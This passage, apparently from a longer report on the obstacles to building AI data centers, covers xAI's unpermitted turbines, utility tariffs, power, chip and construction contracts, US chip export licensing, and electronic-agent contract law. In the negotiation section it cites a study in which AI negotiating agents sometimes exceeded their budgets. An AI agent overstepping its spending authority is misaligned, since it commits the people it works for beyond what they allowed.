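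Some states have their own environmental review laws. California's covers discretionary approvals by state and local bodies but generally exempts ministerial ones, so the need for an environmental study can depend on whether a county treats a data center permit as discretionary.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran gas turbines for two data center sites before it had air permits for them. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, and the business now goes by SpaceXAI.

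xAI says it built its first data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, in 122 days. The Abilene site took about sixteen months from land clearing to first training work. However, xAI moved into an existing factory, so its figure doesn't include building a shell.

xAI used turbines to supplement the power available from the grid. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that it ran as many as 35 turbines in Memphis that the NAACP said had no permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

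#### The exemption in Mississippi

In July 2025 xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought a site in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away across the state line. On 25 July Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the planned turbines. The department replied four days later that the turbines needed no air permit because they would stay on trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". According to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), the state allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months.

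The first three turbines were on site by 1 August, three days after the letter. The company planned to have 27 by mid-December, a number satellite images later confirmed, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports 59 turbines in July 2026. By the end of that month there were 69.

The NAACP argues that the state had no power to grant the exemption. Federal emissions standards treat a turbine as stationary, even if it sits on a vehicle, as long as it neither propels itself nor is meant to be moved while it is working. The Southaven turbines stand on concrete pads. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, each turbine is more than 100 feet long and weighs 200,000 pounds.

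The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, but for some violations they must first give 60 days' notice. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April, 60 days later. On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the turbines while the case continued.

#### EPA and the Justice Department

In January 2026 EPA said the truck-sized generators used by data centers must meet Clean Air Act standards, according to Columbia Scanner's *Data centers must follow clean air rules with their large generators* (2026). The law firm Clark Hill describes a new EPA category for small and medium-sized turbines that operate for less than 24 months. Owners may not replace one temporary turbine with another to avoid permitting.

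Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026) reports that by May, EPA was considering whether some truck-mounted units could count as mobile sources after all. This change would let developers avoid the stricter permits.

The Justice Department then asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it argued mainly that the federal government could end a citizen's lawsuit if it thought enforcement unwise, and that the court had no role in reviewing its reasons. It also said that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security because the military uses xAI's model Grok. It pointed to Mississippi's decision that the turbines did not need permits.

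#### Where the case stands

Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the lawsuit but could not end it. On 30 October she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether xAI was liable or whether to order the turbines shut down.

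Arnold & Porter expects appeals over both the government's power to end such lawsuits and the status of trailer-mounted turbines (*Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026). On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal the first issue, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

State regulators did not change their approach after the October ruling. They said it did not bind them because they were not a party to the case. They had already let some turbines run for five months beyond the original 12 months because the permanent turbines were late.

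The company does have a permit for the permanent plant. Mississippi approved 41 turbines for the 1.2-gigawatt plant in March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. Opponents challenged that permit too, arguing in part that the company had underestimated emissions. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November.

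In an agreement with the state announced on 30 July, SpaceXAI committed to removing all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, almost two years after the first ones arrived. Under Mississippi's rules, a later permit would not release the company from liability for any earlier illegal construction or operation.

### Why the missing permits did not stop construction

Federal penalties for a single continuing violation can reach $124,426 a day, or about $45 million a year. SpaceXAI plans to invest $20 billion in Southaven. If half of that buys chips with a useful life of five years, leaving them idle for one month would waste about $167 million of their value, more than three years of penalties at the maximum rate for one violation. The NAACP alleges several violations, so the total could be higher, but a company that expected only a fine would have good reason to build before getting a permit.

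SpaceXAI also began other construction at Southaven without stormwater permits, according to state regulators. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that regulators learned of the work at a meeting in July 2026 and confirmed it with a site visit the next day. The company told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, about 0.03 percent of its planned investment.

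An injunction would be a bigger threat, because a company cannot pay to ignore it. But almost six months after the NAACP asked for one, the judge had not ruled, and SpaceXAI had more than doubled the number of turbines. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced two more data centers there around the time of the October ruling.

xAI also had unusual protection. It could show a letter from the state regulator, which a builder that simply ignored the rules could not, and the federal government took its side in court. Without that support, state officials could have ordered the turbines off much sooner. Some Clean Air Act violations are also crimes, so a company's managers may be less willing to take the risk than its balance sheet would suggest.

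The case shows only that a legally required permit might not delay a builder that controls the equipment, has enough money and accepts the legal risk. xAI could start its own turbines without an air permit, but a developer that needs grid power has to wait for the utility to connect it.

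## Contracts for electricity, chips and construction

A developer with a permit to build still needs contracts for electricity, chips and construction, and each supplier can refuse to sign. Suppliers also risk losing money. A utility may build a substation for a data center that never opens, and a builder may order steel for an owner that runs out of money. Many of the usual contract terms make the customer pay for such losses.

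| Contract | Parties | Usual length | What the buyer must pay | Security | Ending it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity service | Utility and customer | About 10 to 15 years | A minimum share of contracted capacity | Cash, letter of credit or parent company's guarantee | Exit fee |
| Power purchase | Generator and buyer | About 10 to 20 years | An agreed price for power delivered, sometimes a fixed volume | Guarantees or letters of credit, often from both sides | Payment for the other side's market loss |
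| Chips and memory | Chip or server maker and buyer | Months to several years | The order price, sometimes with volume commitments | Deposits or prepayment | From free cancellation to loss of the deposit |
| Construction | Owner and general contractor | About one to three years | Monthly payments for completed work | Bonds from the builder, proof of funds from the owner | Payment for work done and the cost of stopping |

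### Electricity service agreements

In an electricity service agreement, a utility promises to serve a customer up to a stated capacity, and the customer promises to pay for it. The main terms usually come from a tariff, a schedule of rates and conditions that state regulators approve.

AEP Ohio, a sister company of the utility that serves the Abilene area, stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because it was short of grid capacity. In July 2025 the state's regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to adopt a tariff for data centers, based on a settlement with the state's consumer advocate and others. The tariff requires large customers to pay for at least 85 percent of their capacity for up to 12 years. The percentage is lower for smaller customers, a distinction news reports often omit.

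Under AEP Ohio's *data center tariff*, a customer with more than 75 megawatts of contracted capacity must pay for at least 57.5 megawatts plus all capacity above 75, up to a limit of 85 percent of the total. The limit takes effect at about 117 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt customer pays for at least 82.5 megawatts and a 500-megawatt customer for at least 425. The minimum can be higher for a customer that has recently used more than its contracted capacity, because the utility also counts 85 percent of the customer's highest monthly demand in the past 11 months.

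The 12 years consist of a ramp of up to four years, while the data center fills with equipment, and at least eight years after that, according to the law firm Vorys. To illustrate the cost, suppose the charges are $10 a month for each kilowatt (a round number, not AEP Ohio's rate) and the customer contracts for 100, 200, 300 and 400 megawatts in the four ramp years and 500 megawatts after that.

| Commitment of a 500-megawatt customer | Amount at $10 per kilowatt a month |
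|---|---|
| Minimum charges over the four ramp years | $102 million |
| Minimum charges in each later year | $51 million |
| Minimum charges over 12 years | $510 million |
| Exit fee of three years' minimum charges | $153 million |

If the data center turned out to need only 300 megawatts, its owner would still pay for 425, including $15 million a year for capacity it did not use.

Power Magazine reports that the proposed AEP Ohio terms let a customer leave five years after the ramp by paying an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges. A customer with the shortest permitted contract would have exactly three years left at that point, so leaving would save it nothing on those charges. A customer can reduce the fee by asking AEP Ohio to assign up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center that wants it.

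AEP Ohio also requires collateral equal to half of the minimum charges unless the customer meets credit standards, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. In the example, that would be $255 million over the full 12 years. Vorys describes the standards as ratings of A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash of more than ten times the collateral, which here would be over $2.5 billion.

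These are modest sums for a company like Microsoft or Amazon. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abilene, a finished 500-megawatt site with its chips would cost about $13 billion, so 12 years of minimum charges would add about 4 percent. The commitment is much harder for a small developer that hopes to find a tenant later, because it must sign before the site earns any income.

By New Project Media's count, AEP Ohio has signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts under the tariff, on top of 12,219 megawatts before it. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "more speculative or uncertain" projects did not sign, as intended. That may describe most of the projects that did not sign, but a developer with a sound project and weak credit would also have dropped out, and the totals do not separate the two groups.

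Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility for northern Illinois, uses separate contracts, called transmission security agreements, for transmission costs. Each customer commits to ten years of transmission payments and provides collateral for them. T&D World's *ComEd Announces New Transmission Security Agreements* reports that the first eight agreements covered more than 6.5 gigawatts and over $2 billion in charges. If a data center uses less power than planned, its owner pays the shortfall.

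ComEd's finances show why it wants this security. Connecting 30 data centers will cost about $3.1 billion, and developers have paid $721 million in deposits, according to CBS News' *It's estimated to cost ComEd more than $3 billion*. Consumer groups warn that other customers could have to cover $2 billion. ComEd replies that the groups overlook $1.1 billion in lines of credit and that deposits will grow as the projects advance.

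### Power purchase agreements

AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not generate it, so its data center customers also need an energy supplier. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 500-megawatt data center running constantly would spend $219 million a year on energy, over four times the minimum delivery charge in the example above.

Large buyers often sign a power purchase agreement directly with the owner of a power plant. The agreement fixes a price, or a formula for one, over many years. In June 2025 the power producer Talen Energy announced that it would sell Amazon up to 1,920 megawatts from its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. Talen expected about $18 billion in revenue from the contract at full volume.

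If one side defaults, it normally owes the other the difference between the contract price and the market price for the remaining years. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $80 per megawatt-hour for 500 megawatts, and the market price falls to $60. If the buyer walks away with ten years left, the generator loses about $88 million a year, or $876 million before any discount for early payment. A generator will want to know that the buyer, or a parent company that guarantees its debts, could pay that much. The buyer has a similar worry, because a generator could be tempted to default if prices rose.

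Governments have started to influence who may sign these contracts and on what terms. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 states in PJM's region called for an auction to finance $15 billion of new power plants. Heatmap's *How Trump Made an Electricity Price Deal With Democrats* describes 15 years of payments, which data centers would fund whether or not they used the power. In August 2026 an order from Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania offered faster permit reviews to data centers that bring new power supplies. Utility Dive reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected the order to make it harder for owners of existing plants to sign long-term contracts with data centers in the state, though Talen's deal with Amazon appeared safe.

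### Orders for chips and memory

A smaller buyer usually gets AI chips through a server maker or rents them from a cloud provider. Nvidia warned in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that most of its sales were on purchase orders, which customers could cancel or delay with little notice and no penalty. But Nvidia places non-cancellable orders with its suppliers, so it has good reason to favor customers whose forecasts it trusts.

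The largest buyers negotiate longer agreements. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a nominal price, in stages that depend on chip purchases and AMD's share price. AMD was trying to win business from Nvidia and in effect paid its customer to commit, whereas a utility requires a new customer to put up money.

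AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in volume: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In December 2025, Micron said it had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 supply. A new buyer that approached Micron the next month would have had to wait or persuade an existing customer to give up part of its share. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory production that could reach 900,000 wafers a month. A letter of intent generally records a plan, and the binding order comes later.

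### Construction contracts

The owner of a data center usually hires a general contractor, which hires specialist firms for the electrical, cooling and structural work. Under a common arrangement, the owner pays the actual cost plus a fee, up to a guaranteed maximum price. The contractor bills monthly for completed work, and the owner often holds back 5 or 10 percent of each payment until the project ends.

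The contractor may provide a performance bond, in which an insurer promises to pay if the contractor fails to finish. In return, the contractor can ask for proof that the owner has the money. If the owner cancels for its own reasons, it pays for the work done and materials on order, and covers the contractor's cost of leaving the site.

Construction contracts often require the contractor to pay for each day of delay, but the contractor will insist on a cap. A month of idle chips at a site like Southaven could waste about $167 million, and covering that loss could eliminate the contractor's profit on the whole job. The owner therefore keeps most of the risk of delay and has to choose a contractor it expects to finish on time.

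Work often starts before the parties have agreed on everything. In November 2025 the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox announced a limited notice to proceed from Applied Digital, a data center developer, on a one-gigawatt gas plant worth over $1.5 billion. Such a notice lets the builder start on design or order parts with long delivery times while the full contract is still being negotiated, up to a spending limit. This saves time, but the owner has to pay for the early work even if it never signs the full contract.

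### The disputes of August 2026

Two disputes that reached FERC in August 2026 show how much can go wrong even for developers with money and experienced lawyers. In the first, Microsoft objected to contracts that it had not signed but would have to pay for.

The contracts between American Transmission Co. (ATC), which owns the lines, and We Energies, the local utility, cover transmission for Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. ATC would charge We Energies for the full transmission capacity requested for the campus, even if Microsoft used less, and We Energies would pass on the cost. Urban Milwaukee's *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs* (2026) reports that charges would start when the new lines enter service and continue for 15 years after the last one does.

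According to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, We Energies' parent company is ATC's largest shareholder, and the two utilities did not consult Microsoft before filing. In its protest of 21 August, Microsoft said that the contracts contained errors and contradictions, that large customers could pay twice for the same facilities, and that the early termination fee could far exceed the equipment's remaining value. It also objected that the utilities could later change some terms without asking it.

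Utility Dive's *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (2026) reports that Microsoft asked FERC for a settlement judge to help the parties negotiate. ATC replied that the contracts protect other customers from Microsoft's costs. Wisconsin's regulator considered them an improvement on past practice but wanted more work on the rates. A local consumer group thought the charges were probably too low. In October ATC was still waiting for FERC to approve charges that would bring in about $138 million in 2027, according to Insight on Business' *ATC projects rate decrease with data center charges*.

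The second dispute concerns a signed contract. PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture of two property developers, plans a 1.8-gigawatt, $20 billion data center in Joliet, Illinois, and had a transmission security agreement with ComEd. In July 2026 ComEd told FERC that it was canceling this agreement and two others because the customers' applications for retail service had been withdrawn. New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest* reports that PowerHouse said it had received no advance notice and did not want to cancel.

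PowerHouse and ComEd disagreed about when PowerHouse had to pay a security deposit. PowerHouse sued ComEd, and on 14 August it asked FERC to reject ComEd's cancellation of its contract, accusing ComEd of abusing its monopoly. FERC rejected the cancellation on 22 September (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects ComEd’s cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract*). Commissioner LaCerte was also skeptical of the developer, because the project's only security was a $1 letter of credit. At the average rate in ComEd's first eight agreements, a customer of this size would owe roughly $550 million in transmission charges over ten years.

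FERC had accepted the agreement earlier in the year without judging whether its terms were fair. FERC presumes that a contract is reasonable if sophisticated parties negotiated it freely, according to a commissioner's statement in *Docket No. ER26-1032-000*. PowerHouse's complaint casts doubt on that presumption, since a developer that has chosen a site in Joliet cannot buy its connection from another utility. The September ruling did not settle the dispute over a retail service agreement that ComEd had also canceled, which was before the Illinois regulator.

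### Why consent is harder to get than a signature

Getting the other side to offer acceptable terms can take years, even though signing these contracts takes minutes. AEP Ohio, for example, would not have accepted any offer from a new data center during its moratorium.

When supply is short, the seller can also choose among customers or keep the supply for itself. In a lawsuit in Montana, the businessman Rick Tabish claims that a Texas investment fund promised him power for a data center, bought his land beside a substation and then kept the power for its own data center. Ehrlick reports in *Data center dispute says Texas firm tricked Montana company* that, according to the defense, the parties had agreed only to discuss a power supply, and Tabish could not meet his obligations. The court has not yet ruled, but a firm contract with a delivery date would have left much less to dispute.

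Most utilities have less freedom, because the law requires them to serve customers in their territory. They can still dispute how much power they must deliver, when, and who pays. NV Energy, Nevada's main utility, signed agreements with the developer Tract for two campuses that would need over two gigawatts, nearly a third of the utility's generating capacity. CBS News' *Nevada energy company sues data center in first-of-its-kind fight* reports that Tract accuses NV Energy of refusing to deliver the power it promised and of still demanding that Tract start $1 billion in grid upgrades. Tract asked for private arbitration in June 2026, and NV Energy sued to stop it, arguing that only the state's regulator can decide these questions.

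Sellers also want a customer they can sue and that will still be able to pay in ten years. A company with weak credit may need a stronger one to guarantee its payments. In August 2025 Google agreed to guarantee about $3.2 billion of lease payments by Fluidstack, a young cloud company, to the data center owner TeraWulf. The guarantee helped TeraWulf raise money for construction, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

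### What AI can do in procurement and negotiation

AI systems can already do much of the paperwork. In a 2025 comparison by the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai, the best AI model produced a reliable first draft of a contract about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for human lawyers. The models in that test are now more than a year old. The drafting tasks were much smaller than a power contract for a gigawatt campus, where a mistake in the termination clause could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

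AI should also be good at comparing bids. A model can read every supplier's offer, put the prices on the same basis and calculate what the buyer would owe if the project were a year late. The AEP Ohio calculations above are an example, and software could repeat them for every utility that publishes a tariff.

The best-known results from real negotiations come from Walmart, which used Pactum's chatbot to negotiate with smaller suppliers. Van Hoek and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) that the pilot reached agreement with 64 percent of 89 suppliers, in an average of 11 days, and saved 1.5 percent on price. These were routine purchases such as shopping carts. Walmart also had more bargaining power than its suppliers, whereas a data center developer often negotiates with a monopoly or a seller that has other buyers waiting.

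*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that people had designed. Warm agents reached agreement more often, while dominant ones were better at claiming value for themselves. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models got better prices in simulated consumer sales, but that agents sometimes exceeded their budgets or accepted bad deals. A company could limit the damage from such mistakes by requiring a person to approve any large commitment, which would add little time to a negotiation that takes months.

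Better negotiators could agree on drafts faster, spot unfair terms like those Microsoft complained about, and find suppliers that a human team would miss. They might also find trades that suit both sides, such as an earlier grid connection in return for flexible demand.

Money can partly overcome the credit obstacle. AEP Ohio accepts collateral from customers without strong credit ratings, so a company run largely by AI could in principle qualify if it had a few hundred million dollars to put up. That money would have to come from the company's own earnings or from investors and lenders, who would decide for themselves whether to trust the company. Whether a program could legally bind the company is a separate question.

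A higher offer may move one buyer ahead of another, but neither money nor skill can increase the total supply until someone builds more memory factories, turbines and power lines. Their builders also need permits, financing and long-term contracts.

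## Export licenses for AI chips

A developer does not need a license to install chips in an American data center, but it may need an export license from the US government to use the same chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses, mostly at its discretion. The department changed the rules several times in 2026, loosening them in January for some sales to China and in July for the United Arab Emirates, then tightening them in November for overseas data centers.

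### How the rules reached their present form

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage. A Chinese company could have avoided the first controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in another country. Since November 2023, exporters have therefore also needed a license to supply companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go elsewhere.

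In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 license requirement still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. One industry source in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) estimated that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in the meantime.

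BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule and added narrower controls. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects public comments.

### Which shipments need a license

Whether a chip export needs a license depends on where the chips are going, who they are for and whom the data center will serve. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which exports already required a license before November. The new rule added five countries where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

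| Destination or buyer | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| China and Macau | License required. BIS considers the H200 and weaker chips case by case and normally refuses stronger ones |
| Companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, at sites in third countries | License required and normally refused |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License required, except for US-headquartered companies, subject to monthly reports |
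| United Arab Emirates | License required unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities |
| Most close allies, such as Britain and Japan | No license, unless the data center supplies significant computing power to companies from China or another restricted country |

Microsoft could therefore expand a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company would need one for the same chips.

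The Emirates' position changed twice within months. In July, the United States moved the country into Country Group A:5, its most trusted export category, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that this would let the Emirati government obtain AI chips without a license. The November rule restored a license requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restored earlier license requirements for groups including D:4, which has long included Saudi Arabia.

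#### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

Until November, the controls applied mainly to the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could rent time on chips in another country and train a model without importing any hardware. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country.

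BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 750 of these chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That is less than one percent of the computing power xAI used to train Grok 4.

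BIS adds connected sites together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. Renting to an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company counts too. The rule exempts computing that only runs commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store.

Exporters have to ask the data center how it checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data center will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use. The exporter must therefore rely on the data center's records, and a sale can be stopped if the data center refuses to share them.

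A license can also become necessary years after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* points out that the owner or operator of an existing data center must get a license if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Owners or operators of data centers that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule may also create problems for past deals. BIS claims that its older controls always covered data centers where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about earlier deployments open to dispute. Even so, companies that had read the controls more narrowly must now decide whether to report themselves.

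### How BIS decides an application

According to BIS, only a person or company in the United States may apply for a license to export from the country. The applicant must be the exporter, with the authority to control the shipment. An agent may prepare the application if it has written authorization. When a company applies, someone there must vouch for the answers and may be personally liable if they are false.

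The exporter files the application online. BIS can decide some applications alone, but for AI chips it normally consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. According to BIS, the State Department's main concerns include regional stability, which is the legal ground for many of the chip controls.

Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the BIS official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal the decision, even over a single shipment, to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President.

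Under BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*, the government has to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of registration. The count excludes several kinds of delay, including pre-license checks on the foreign buyer and consultations with other governments. Nvidia said that getting its H200 licenses took more than half a year, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The company did not say how much of that time the departments spent reviewing complete applications.

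### The H200 and China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, an older chip that is still useful for training AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

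#### What the exporter has to certify

To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify or show that:

- exports will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States
- total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no prohibited party will get remote access
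- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and has physical security at the site
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the country

If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, for example, it could export up to 500,000 to China. The exporter can calculate this limit from its own sales records, but it has to rely on the buyer for information about customer screening and site security. It must also list the buyer's intended remote users in China and six other countries.

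Some conditions continue after the sale. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of a model trained on them to a user not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. BIS can check the exporter's statements by any method it considers appropriate, but officials in Washington would find it hard to tell who has copied a model's weights in China.

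The laboratory certifies that the chips match the application, and it can test a sample from each batch. It must not have a financial interest in any party to the deal. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

The testing requirement also makes the chips more expensive. Testing must take place in the United States, but the factories that make the chips are mostly in Asia, so the chips have to be imported first. Importers would presumably pay a 25 percent tariff on them, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

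#### Many licenses and few deliveries

From December 2025 to May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and the Commerce Department approved just over 879,000, or about a quarter. Goel reports these figures in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, citing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

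BIS refused applications to supply ByteDance and Alibaba with more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. The January rule had kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. As a result, Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia.

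The approvals led to few deliveries at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July 2026 that very few chips had been delivered, according to Head Topics. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported the same month that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible. The records released in November label the licenses "Approved, not shipped", but they cover approvals only up to May (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

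Sales picked up later in the year, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia gave no public reason and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China.

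These figures are hard to reconcile. If the quarter's revenue had come from all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in another period or the estimate for Hong Kong is too high. Either way, the July statement no longer describes the whole year.

### The second approval

The chips were waiting in Hong Kong because importing them also requires China's permission. The Chinese government wants its technology companies to buy Chinese processors and has restricted H200 imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first deliveries China allowed. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, a small fraction of the number the American licenses permitted.

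China also required the companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, according to James. The American rules, however, normally forbid the companies to use the chips in third countries. Hong Kong is one of the few places that might satisfy both governments, because US export controls treat it as part of China.

Other governments can add their own conditions. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

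### What better paperwork can change

BIS estimates that its standard application takes 29.7 minutes to submit. Collecting the evidence for an H200 sale takes much longer, and an AI system could do much of that work. It could check thousands of remote users against lists of prohibited companies or trace a customer's owners through several countries. An exporter with complete records would get fewer questions and might save weeks.

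However, even the best H200 application would probably have failed in November 2025, when BIS still presumed denial. It had a real chance two months later because the President had changed his mind about the policy. The speed of review also depends on what senior officials want. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

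Exporters had even less influence over the timing of the November rule. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule, which came out during talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. Congress may also gain the power to block chip exports to China, through a bill called the AI Overwatch Act.

An AI developer building in the United States does not need an export license for its chips. This applies to the Nvidia racks at Abilene and would apply to a new site in Ohio or Texas. The January rule also favors American buyers, since exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Developers face export licensing mainly when they look abroad for power or land, for example in the Gulf, where they may find plenty of electricity but still have to wait for the US government to approve the chips.

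## What the law lets software sign and what it reserves for people

An AI system that has found a transformer supplier and settled on a price still has to commit its company to the purchase. American law has let software do this for more than 25 years, as long as the contract binds a person or company behind it. The law is stricter about who may direct a corporation, seal a drawing or certify a permit application.

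### Contracts made by software

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000 to give electronic contracts the same legal standing as paper ones. The act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, covers electronic agents in section 7001(h). A court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

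That person can be a company, because the act's definition of a person includes corporations and partnerships. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, an electronic signature must also be one that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A program can therefore apply the signature, but the signature legally belongs to the company that uses the program.

Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia have adopted a more detailed law, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer. New York has its own statute, which does not mention electronic agents, although Proskauer thinks courts could use E-SIGN to fill the gap. Companies often choose New York law for large commercial contracts, so the gap could affect data center contracts.

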